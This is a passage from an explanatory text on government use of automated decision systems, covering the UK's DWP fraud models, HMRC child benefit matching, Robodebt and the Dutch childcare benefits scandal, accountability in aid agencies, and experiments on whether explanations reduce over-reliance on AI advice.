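| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The results for people aged 55 to 65 are hard to defend because the model referred them nearly three times as often, and those referrals were much less likely to be correct. Whether the nationality result is fair depends on how fairness is defined. Referrals of UK and non-UK nationals were about equally likely to be correct, but legitimate non-UK applicants faced far more checks, so the model would fail the test Amsterdam chose. People who reported an illness were less likely to be referred, which does not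 fit the Lab's broad claim about disabled claimants, at least for this model in that year.

The department concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it. A referral typically delayed a legitimate payment by one day. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. The department could not say what the model had cost.

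Staff who handle these referrals see no score and do not know that the model picked the request. The department also mixes in some requests that the model rated low-risk, which lets it estimate how much fraud the model misses. This approach is nearly the opposite of Amsterdam's, and it probably protects better against automation bias, because staff cannot defer to a score they never see. But they also cannot notice when the model keeps flagging people for a bad reason, so someone else has to look for the pattern.

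### Secret criteria

The department argues that publishing its criteria would help people cheat. For advances, this is a serious argument. Trendall reports that the online service received a suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims in its first 18 months. The argument is weaker for the case reviews, which DWP describes as "not fraud investigations", designed to find changes that people have not reported, because someone who forgot to report a pay rise is not trying to get around the selection rules.

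The department also keeps more than the criteria secret. Its public record of the advances model withholds details in 17 fields, including some about how it collects and stores data. In one heavily redacted data protection assessment for the case reviews, a section on automation gave only the assurance that "there will always be a human intervention", according to a thread with that title on a forum for welfare advisers.

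The department's earlier assurances are a reason to want the figures as well. Its 2023–24 annual report stated that its analysis of the advances model raised no immediate concerns of discrimination. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* later reported that the analysis, which campaigners had obtained through a freedom of information request, showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Such disparities can be small or have a good explanation, but outsiders could not judge that until they saw the figures.

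A regulator can sometimes inspect details of a model that the public cannot see. The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, saw classified details of the advances model and accepted that nationality was not among its risk factors. But Amsterdam's model did not use nationality either, and its first version still wrongly flagged non-Western nationals at almost twice the rate of Western ones. Checking a model's inputs is therefore not enough to rule out unequal error rates. The department could publish totals of correct and mistaken selections for each group, as Amsterdam did, without showing fraudsters which answers to avoid.

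### Child benefit and missing return journeys

A selection system can go badly wrong without any machine learning. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), used travel records to look for parents who had left the country and were still claiming child benefit. Comparing sets of records in this way is called data matching. A simple rule might treat a recorded departure with no recorded return as a sign of emigration. Such a rule is not trained on past cases, so there is no model to retrain when it fails.

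Polish Express, citing the Guardian, reports that HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 parents. Of these, 17,048 were entitled to the payments, just over 1,100 were not, and more than 5,500 cases remained unresolved. The share of parents whose payments were rightly stopped was therefore between about 5 and 28 per cent, depending on how many of the unresolved claimants were entitled. One family never took their flight because a child had a seizure at check-in. Another parent had gone abroad to collect her husband's remains, and the records did not show her return.

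HMRC made these mistakes worse by stopping the money first and leaving parents to prove that they were in the country. In a Universal Credit review, staff normally ask for evidence before they correct a payment. An official could have prevented much of the harm by doing the same. For parents with jobs, officials could often have settled the question from recent payroll records without contacting the family. The reason for the suspension was also easy to state and disprove, unlike a score built from many features, but that helped parents only after they had lost the payment.

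### American food stamps

The US federal government now threatens states with financial penalties if their food-stamp programmes make too many payment errors. According to Marketplace, states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications for likely mistakes before benefits go out. The threat of penalties gives states more reason to count the errors a system catches than the eligible families it delays. Before buying a system, a state could have staff check a random sample of applications without seeing the software's flags, then compare their findings with the flags.

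## Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and aid agencies: who answers for a wrong decision

Restarting a wrongly stopped payment repairs that case but does not settle who must answer for the mistake. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or supervisor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An agency that publishes a statement of regret but takes no questions meets only a small part of this definition.

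Accountability differs from moral responsibility and legal liability. Suppose the official with forty files to clear confirms the family's rejection, and the decision turns out to be wrong. She is accountable if a supervisor can demand her reasons and discipline her. Whether she is morally responsible, in the sense of deserving blame, depends on what she knew or should have known and whether she could have acted on it. Legal liability is a duty to compensate someone or accept a penalty, and it can fall on the agency even when no employee was at fault. An accountability gap exists when harm occurs but no forum can make anyone explain it, judge them and impose consequences.

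### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. It used a simple rule and no machine learning. The department took the yearly income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly over the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had declared. But Australian law bases benefits on what people actually earn in each fortnight.

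Take an invented student who works full-time from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns A$26,000. She then stops work, starts a course and claims a student payment of $400 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. Under a simplified version of the rules, a student can earn $400 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each dollar above that reduces the payment by 50 cents. She earns nothing while studying, correctly declares this, and receives the full payment. The software spreads her wages over the whole year:

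averaged income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 per fortnight

supposed overpayment = ($1,000 − $400) × 0.5 = $300 per fortnight

supposed debt = $300 × 13 = $3,900

The department's 10 per cent penalty brings the demand to $4,290, but she owes nothing. She and the employer both reported the right amount, so checking the inputs would not reveal the mistake.

Deanna Amato, whose court case forced the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had a debt of this kind. She had worked for half the year before studying, and told the Royal Commission into the scheme that the error was "really obvious". Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who earns $800 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should have their payment reduced by $200 under the same simplified rules, but averaging treats this as $400 each fortnight, which leads to no reduction.

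Income averaging would have worked for people with steady wages, but few recipients had them. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* summarises an analysis of government data for the commission, which found that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment payment had a stable income over the year. The department had its own warning before the launch. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand.

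### Taking the officer out

Before Robodebt, the department had matched its records with tax data for years. When the two differed, an officer opened the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year this way. They seldom averaged income, and usually only when the recipient agreed that the result was accurate. Averaging did little harm when an officer first checked that it suited the case.

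Robodebt's budget depended on doing without that officer. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces at length the commission's overview, which describes a plan to review 866,857 possible overpayments, mostly online. Recipients had to explain the difference themselves. If they did not reply, or gave no explanation the department accepted, the software averaged their income and raised a debt. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website.

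Many people had little chance of defending themselves. The reviews went back up to five years, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some letters went to old addresses. Other people received the letter, logged on and correctly confirmed their yearly income, but were not warned that the software would then average it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* argues that the department could have demanded the missing pay records itself. Instead, the department moved the burden of proof to the people least able to obtain those records.

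In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that it would decide most cases by averaging. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

Some officers still worked on these cases but had little power to correct them. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a page compiled by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes a whistleblower's complaint from early 2017 that officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that the person or employer had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the claims but introduced a manual check, which the commission took as confirmation that some of the concerns were valid.

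### The legal warnings

The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. The table shows the main points where lawyers or outside bodies could have stopped the scheme.

| When | Warning or check | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with the law | Human Services officials took the references to averaging out of the proposal |
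| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme | Social Services sent a new, favourable legal opinion and gave a false account of why the earlier one no longer applied |
| During the scheme | Tribunal members set aside debts that rested only on averaging | Human Services corrected those cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors concluded in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
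| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged data alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November |

In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a document warning that the law needed to change. Within two weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that said no new law was necessary. The version that reached ministers did not mention averaging and claimed that the method of assessing income would not change.

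An overseer who depends on an agency for information can lend it credibility. The Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt made the scheme harder to stop. In April 2017 he reported that the department's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited this for years as proof that the scheme was legal.

The tribunal did better in individual cases, but only for people who appealed, and nobody used its decisions to audit the whole system. If averaging could not prove one person's debt, it could not prove anyone else's debt without other evidence. But the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily use them. The department also did not appeal to the higher level, where a ruling would have had more authority.

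### What happened to those responsible

The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. The commission, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had acted dishonestly to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. It knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money, and criticised both departments for not reviewing the whole scheme in response.

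The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. In their joint *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*, ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek said the government had accepted all the recommendations, some of them in principle.

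Penalties for individuals were much slower and lighter. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first refused to investigate the six people Holmes had referred. The commission argued that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and, unlike the Australian Public Service Commission, could not impose a sanction (The Canberra Times, *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*). *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music* (Wong, 2024) reports that the public service inquiry then found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had headed the Department of Human Services.

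But the public service commission could not punish either of them, because they had left their posts. Others escaped sanctions by resigning or retiring, according to Austaxpolicy's *Australian Public Service Commissioner releases Robodebt Code of Conduct Inquiry report*, and the rest received penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. Another forum had declined to act partly because the commission could impose sanctions, but the commission had no power over the most senior people it found at fault.

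The NACC's inspector later criticised how the commission had reached its refusal, and in April 2025 the commission opened an investigation. NACC (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. According to ACOSS (2026), the national body for community services, those four included Morrison and Campbell.

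The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says that key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial and that the remaining evidence was too weak. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that an anti-corruption commission can force people to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot then use those answers against them. In Bovens's terms, the forum gained an explanation by giving up some of the consequences. That may be worthwhile when the public needs to know how a scheme survived for four years, but many of the people it harmed wanted both an explanation and consequences.

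Compensation came separately, through a class action. Claimants received about $112 million in 2022 under the first settlement. The Federal Court approved a second on 23 June 2026, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the additional compensation at $475 million, which taxpayers, including some of Robodebt's victims, are paying. Beach's (2026) judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* links the reopening of the case to new evidence from the Royal Commission. The inquiry could not award damages, but the documents it made public made a larger award possible.

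### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials did review the cases that software selected, but they knew too little about why it had selected them. The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a risk model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain mistakes. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored each application, and an official manually checked the highest-scoring ones. Until 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

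The official learned that an application was high-risk but not why. She could ask the parents for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, but she could not tell whether the score came from a suspicious claim or from the applicant's nationality. She therefore could not discount a score that had been given for a bad reason, and she would have seen a pattern of discrimination as a series of unrelated files. The parents knew even less. Many learned only that a document was missing, not which one, and when they later asked for their files they received pages of blacked-out text.

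Most of the financial damage came from what officials did after a case reached them. The authority read the law strictly, so a parent who could not prove that she had paid a small part of the cost herself could lose the entire benefit. If she had received €10,000 for the year and could not account for €500 of her own contribution, she might have to repay it all. The authority also labelled many parents' conduct deliberate or grossly negligent, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans. Tens of thousands of families fell into debt, and some lost their homes or their jobs.

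The authority did not find all of the affected families through the risk model. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that had arranged the childcare. A fair model would therefore have changed which families officials investigated, but it would not have prevented the scandal. Even a reviewer who had full reasons for a score would still have applied a ruinous rule unless she could depart from it.

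The Dutch authority received warnings similar to those in Australia. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of more than 200 families, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote an internal memo advising that it had acted wrongly in the same case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, and its judges later apologised. The Australian tribunal, by contrast, had cancelled debts, but the department carried on.

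In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), published in December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, stayed on as caretaker and also led the next government. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality, and later €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Parents whom the state recognised as victims could receive at least €30,000.

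The Dutch affair had forums, judgements and consequences, but the consequences rarely reached the people who made the decisions. The fines moved money from one part of the state to another. The cabinet's resignation was a real political penalty, but a weak one for the prime minister, who kept his job.

### Does anyone have to answer?

Some philosophers argue that this is more than a matter of weak enforcement, and that automated decisions can leave nobody who could fairly answer for them. Applied to decision support, the argument has four steps:

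1. People should answer for a decision only if they knew enough to judge it and had enough control to change it.
2. The reviewer lacks that knowledge and control, because she sees a score without its reasons and has little time or authority to reject it.
3. The designers controlled the system but could not foresee what it would do in this case.
4. Nobody else was close enough to the decision, so nobody should answer for it.

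The third step comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which introduced the idea. A manufacturer can normally predict what a machine will do, and an operator who ignores the instructions takes over the blame. Matthias argued that this arrangement can fail when a machine keeps learning after its release, because neither manufacturer nor operator can predict or fully control its behaviour. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

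Robodebt does not fit his description at all. It applied a fixed rule, officials had figures showing that the rule's results usually differed from manual calculations, and lawyers had explained why. The Dutch model learned from data, but people chose to include nationality, withhold reasons from reviewers and demand the whole benefit back.

The third step proves less than it seems to, even when nobody can predict a model's individual outputs. Suppose tests show that a tool wrongly rejects 2 per cent of qualifying families, and an agency uses it on 50,000 of them. Its designers cannot name the families it will reject, but they can expect about 1,000. An agency that knows this and provides no quick way to correct the mistakes can be held responsible for that decision. Matthias's argument is stronger when a well-tested system fails in a way that nobody had reason to look for, because it may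 then be unfair to blame anyone.

It would still be fair to ask someone to explain and repair the harm, which is a problem for the first step. Knowledge and control are conditions for blame, but Bovens's definition does not require them for an explanation. A parliament can call a minister who knew nothing about a faulty model and ask why she did not know. Imposing consequences requires more care, since it would be wrong to dismiss an official for something she could not have prevented. An agency can pay compensation without anyone deciding that a particular employee deserved punishment.

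Thompson's 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials describes another difficulty, the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. In Robodebt, one team proposed averaging, other officials removed it from the paperwork, ministers approved the plan, and lawyers left advice in draft, so each group could blame another.

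The Royal Commission nevertheless traced many of these steps to named people, because drafts and emails had survived. It had more trouble with meetings in October 2014 where nobody kept minutes. The problem of many hands is therefore partly one of auditability, and good records reduce it. Even perfect records would not remove it, because the combined harm can be far worse than anything one person did. A reprimand may be a fitting response to one lawyer's failure to finalise an opinion, yet seem absurdly small given hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts.

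Elish (2019) warned of nearly the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, even when the operator had little control. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. The caseworker whose signature appears on a Swedish employment letter she may not edit is in a similar position, as is any reviewer whose agency answers every complaint by saying that a person made the final decision.

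In both welfare scandals, however, the damage fell mainly on recipients rather than frontline staff. Robodebt had removed most of the staff from the process. Recipients had to do the checking that officers used to do, and those who failed received the debt and a penalty for supposedly misreporting their income. Dutch parents came to be seen as fraudsters because of missing paperwork. Blame can fall on the person the decision is about, who has even less control than the reviewer.

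The best reply to the whole argument is that institutions create the gap when they choose how to deploy a system. The reviewer in the second step lacks reasons, time and authority because of such choices. A manager decided what her screen would show and how many files she would clear, and can be asked to defend those decisions. Green's proposal to make agencies justify human oversight before they rely on it follows similar reasoning.

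Holding only the institution to account lets individuals avoid responsibility, and the institution's fines come from public money. Holmes referred named people to other bodies for this reason. The institution should always explain and repair a wrong decision, while personal penalties should depend on what each person knew and did. By that test, Withnell and Wilson bore considerable responsibility, and an officer whom the department had forbidden to check old payslips bore very little.

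### When the decision-maker is an aid agency

All of this assumes that some forum has power over the institution. Australians had a tribunal, a federal court and a statute that said how to calculate their benefits. Someone who loses a ration usually has none of these. Few countries' laws entitle a person to a particular amount of food from an aid agency, so even a sympathetic judge might find that the agency had broken no rule. In Kenya, for instance, the agencies and the government department that applied the ration categories had also set them.

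Immunity makes it even harder to sue a UN agency. A 1946 convention protects the UN from lawsuits unless it waives its immunity. The convention also requires the UN to provide another way to settle private claims, but people cannot necessarily enforce this duty. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, victims sued in New York and argued that the UN had lost its immunity by offering them no settlement process. An American appeals court rejected the argument in 2016. A family that lost its food aid because of a faulty automated score would face the same obstacle.

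Some immunity is reasonable because, without it, a hostile government could use its courts to seize food or punish an agency for helping people it opposes. That risk justifies protection from national courts, but not from all independent review. An agency could keep its immunity and still agree to follow the rulings of an outside panel. Charities generally lack the UN's immunity, but a displaced person would still need money, a lawyer and a recognised legal claim to sue one.

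Donors, unlike recipients, can demand audits and withdraw funding, which makes them a forum in Bovens's sense. But they may care more about money that reached the wrong people than about families left out. Withdrawing a grant can also hurt the people the agency failed. When the United States stopped paying for food in Kenya, the refugees bore most of the consequences.

Vendors also complicate accountability. Coppi (2026), in *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI*, drew on 70 interviews for Access Now, a digital rights organisation. He found that algorithmic tools often enter aid agencies through updates and add-ons to software they already use. An agency may therefore start using a tool without anyone clearly deciding to adopt it, assessing its risks or signing off on it. Coppi also argues that procurement based mainly on price offers little protection when a product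 keeps changing after the purchase. The objection that institutions choose to deploy these tools is weaker here, although failing to check what an update does is also a choice once agencies know that tools can arrive this way.

An agency may be unable to correct an error it acknowledges. In Maubert, Kemp and Haykowska's *Equipping communities for accountability in the age of artificial intelligence*, practitioners describe data passing through platforms and partner agencies that no single organisation controls. The local worker who entered a family's details often cannot change them in the main database. One interviewee described people in Ukraine who had applied unsuccessfully for international aid and then automatically became ineligible for national support, with no way to appeal or have their details removed. The study rests on twelve interviews and two workshops, so it can't show how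 common such cases are.

Hotlines and complaint boxes are widespread, but according to Maubert and colleagues, agencies designed them mainly for operational problems such as late deliveries. The person who answers can report a missing sack of flour to a warehouse but may have nowhere to send a complaint that the model counted the wrong number of children, particularly if the vendor controls the model. She also works for the organisation that made the decision, and its managers may fear losing donors if they admit a digital failure.

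*Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* (Vinck and Pham, 2026) argues that agencies should not use AI outputs to determine access to aid unless people can appeal and a human decision-maker has clear authority to reverse the result. The reviewer also needs records of inputs and outputs and an understanding of the system's limits. Some agencies will reply that this is impractical during an emergency. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the appeal brief, perhaps a visit within a week from a second worker who can restore the ration on the spot, but a poor one for having no appeal, because the people wrongly excluded are the least able to wait.

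Recipients can usually ask for an explanation, file a complaint and request a correction, but they can seldom force the agency to explain or correct its decision. CLEAR Global, a language charity, has published a guide to help affected communities question the technology that agencies use on them, and better questions may embarrass an agency into answering. Donors could put more pressure on agencies by making part of their funding depend on an independent appeal panel that can order changes, and on published figures for how many appeals succeed and how long people wait.

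## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

An appeal corrects a wrong decision only after the decision has done harm. Agencies hope that explanations will help reviewers catch mistakes earlier, and researchers have run many experiments to test this. A typical experiment shows people a series of recommendations, gives only some of them explanations, and compares the groups' decisions.

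### Scoring a reviewer

If the software is right with probability p, then

accuracy = p × agreement with correct advice + (1 − p) × error recovery

Agreement is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer accepts. A reviewer who accepts everything has an agreement of 1 and an error recovery of 0, so her accuracy equals the software's, p.

It is harder to beat the software than it sounds. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time, and a reviewer accepts 95 per cent of its correct recommendations and fixes 30 per cent of its errors:

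0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885

She has made the decisions slightly worse. Rejecting one correct recommendation in twenty lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and fixing errors raises it by only 3. If an explanation makes her more trusting, so that she accepts 99 per cent of the correct recommendations but fixes only 10 per cent of the errors, accuracy rises to 90.1 per cent. Researchers who measured only accuracy would count this explanation as a success, even though she now misses nine errors in ten instead of seven.

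A reviewer may also agree with advice that matches what she would have decided without it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or both. Twenty of them asked participants for their own answer before showing the advice, which reveals whether the advice changed it. Raees and Papangelis also warn against using ratings of trust as a substitute, since people may trust a system simply because it agrees with them.

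### Visual puzzles and law-test questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that show how much the task matters. The participants, university students of science and technology, earned 10 shekels for each right answer. Two studies used visual puzzles in which the student picks the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

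In the first puzzle study, 27 students answered each question three times: alone, after seeing the software's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. The explanation was either a short text by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the software's answer. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when the students saw the answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, when they saw the explanation. The explanations did make the students more confident. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 when they answered alone, 3.61 after they saw the software's answer, and 3.81 after they saw the explanation.

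The second puzzle study put 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles. The researchers chose puzzles so that the software was right on six and wrong on four. The group working alone got 24.6 per cent right, while the four groups with software got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. The differences between those four groups were not statistically significant. Students who read a language model's explanation fixed 16.2 per cent of the software's errors, while those who saw its estimated probability for each option fixed 37.5 per cent. With groups this small, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

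Explanations worked much better on the law test. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions with the help of a model that got six right.

| What students saw with the model's answer | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
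| Explanation written by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The formula reproduces the last row:

0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725

This was the only group that beat the model's own score of 60 per cent. The explanations helped students accept right answers and fix wrong ones, but the students still left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected. If the model had been right on nine questions in ten, students who accepted right answers and fixed wrong ones at the same rates would have scored 85 per cent, five points below the model.

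Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, whereas for a visual puzzle the reader has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The instructions to the models may also matter. For the law test, the researchers asked the model to comment on each of the four options, so students could weigh the case for one answer against another. For the puzzles, they asked only for the logic behind the best choice. The studies also used different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzle texts and ChatGPT-5 for the law test, so they cannot show which difference was responsible.

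The law-test experiment should be repeated before an agency relies on its result. No group answered the questions without help, so nobody knows how well these students would have done alone. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery, which suggests a copying mistake. The error rate was artificial too. Four wrong answers in ten questions give a student good reason to stay alert, but a caseworker may stop checking software that errs in only one file in fifty.

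### Police officers with a view of their own

Officials usually have a professional opinion about their cases. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), tested how this affects their response to software. In 2021, before language models were in common use, 124 Dutch police officers read up to three scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock system, based on one that the police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places to wait for them. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place most would choose. They then randomly varied whether the system recommended that place or the other, and whether it gave a reason.

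Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice fitted professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice significantly more when it fitted their own judgement, and each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer followed the advice by about 28 per cent. Explanations had no significant effect on trust. This looks like selective adherence. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers may well override a faulty system, but that it will be hard to correct a biased officer with a fair system.

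Even unwelcome advice scored above the middle of the trust scale, so the paper overstates its result when it sometimes says that officers trust only advice that confirms what they thought. The comparison without explanations, where trust differed most, also had a flaw. The officers who received welcome advice in that comparison had more trust in technology generally, by up to 0.6 points. The researchers think that this difference had little effect and that the advice itself may have caused it, but it could account for some of the gap in trust in the advice.

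The formula cannot be applied to this experiment because neither place was the right answer, so an officer who ignored the system may have been either stubborn or wise. The explanations also gave officers very little useful information. In the robbery scenario, one explanation was that "suspects of robberies often flee via the highway". Officers would already have had an opinion on this, and nothing in the scenario allowed them to check it.

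### The cost of checking

An explanation is more useful if it saves the reader work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain from it. Earlier experiments often found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this was because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task, so participants had no reason to check them.

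A study with 731 people used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on an automated system. A simulated system picked one of four exits as the real one and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the system was wrong. The path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50-by-50 grids, but not in the small and medium ones, because in the largest, following a line was far easier than searching the whole maze.

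How often people accepted wrong answers also depended on the form of the explanation and the size of the reward. When the system described the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. When it coloured the path blue from the point where the path crossed a wall, the 15 people in that group accepted no wrong answers. In another study, people followed wrong advice less often when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

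The time it takes an official to find one mistake is roughly the time per check divided by the error rate. If one recommendation in twenty is wrong and a check takes eight minutes, she spends 160 minutes for every mistake she finds. An explanation that cuts the check to one minute reduces this to 20 minutes. But if the software improves until only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, it rises again to 100 minutes. More accurate software therefore makes checking feel like a waste of time, even when a mistake would be just as bad for the family concerned.

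Every wrong answer in the maze tasks came with a visibly broken path, which made explanations more useful for spotting errors than they are when real software gives a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues controlled this to isolate the effect of effort, so their result shows what a good explanation can do, but not how often software produces one.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

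Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A path through a maze does this, as does a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia in reply to a question about where someone was born. Most explanations in experiments instead list the facts that influenced the software's output. Knowing that a defendant's age raised his risk score helps explain the score, but it does not show whether he will reoffend.

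Researchers reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments to see whether people and software together had done better than either alone. The combination did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. It did not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three it did, but people did as well when they saw only the recommendation and the software's confidence. The researchers judged which explanations allowed verification when they already knew the results, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

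Whether people can verify an answer may depend on how well it is explained as well as on the type of question. Cohen and colleagues later took expert-written explanations for their law test from the logical reasoning experiment that produced one of those three results. Their students did much better with explanations written by ChatGPT-5 than with the expert-written ones.

Fok and Weld also describe how small changes to a question can make an explanation useless. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit shows that it can be reached, but not that the other two are further away. The person would need to see the shortest path to each. Aid programmes face this problem whenever they rank people. A list of one family's hardships can show that the family is poor, but an official choosing between two families needs the same facts about both.

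The paper argues that faithfulness matters less than verifiability when someone is making a single decision. That is right, but a system audit still needs faithful explanations. In the invented case, an on-screen prompt to check whether the grown son still lived at home would help the official even if the formula had hardly used that fact. The same prompt would mislead anyone trying to find out why the formula rejects so many families.

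### Reasons for uncertain predictions

Much of the evidence above predates language models that could write fluent explanations. More recent experiments suggest that fluency alone helps little with predictions about people. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked 134 people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and another 150 to guess whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A statistical model made a prediction in each case, and was right 76 per cent of the time on income and 62 per cent on reoffending. GPT-4 then explained how each fact about the person might support the prediction. These explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy or their over-reliance on the model, whether they saw the explanations all at once or one at a time.

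The instructions to GPT-4 largely explain this. It had to find support for the prediction whether or not the prediction was right, so its reasons gave people hardly any help in judging which predictions to doubt. Li and colleagues used a program to choose which reasons to show. The program combined the model's prediction with an estimate of what people would decide unaided, then picked reasons likely to move the participant towards the combined answer. Accuracy rose and over-reliance fell. But an agency that could calculate a better answer could recommend it directly instead of selecting arguments to steer its staff towards it.

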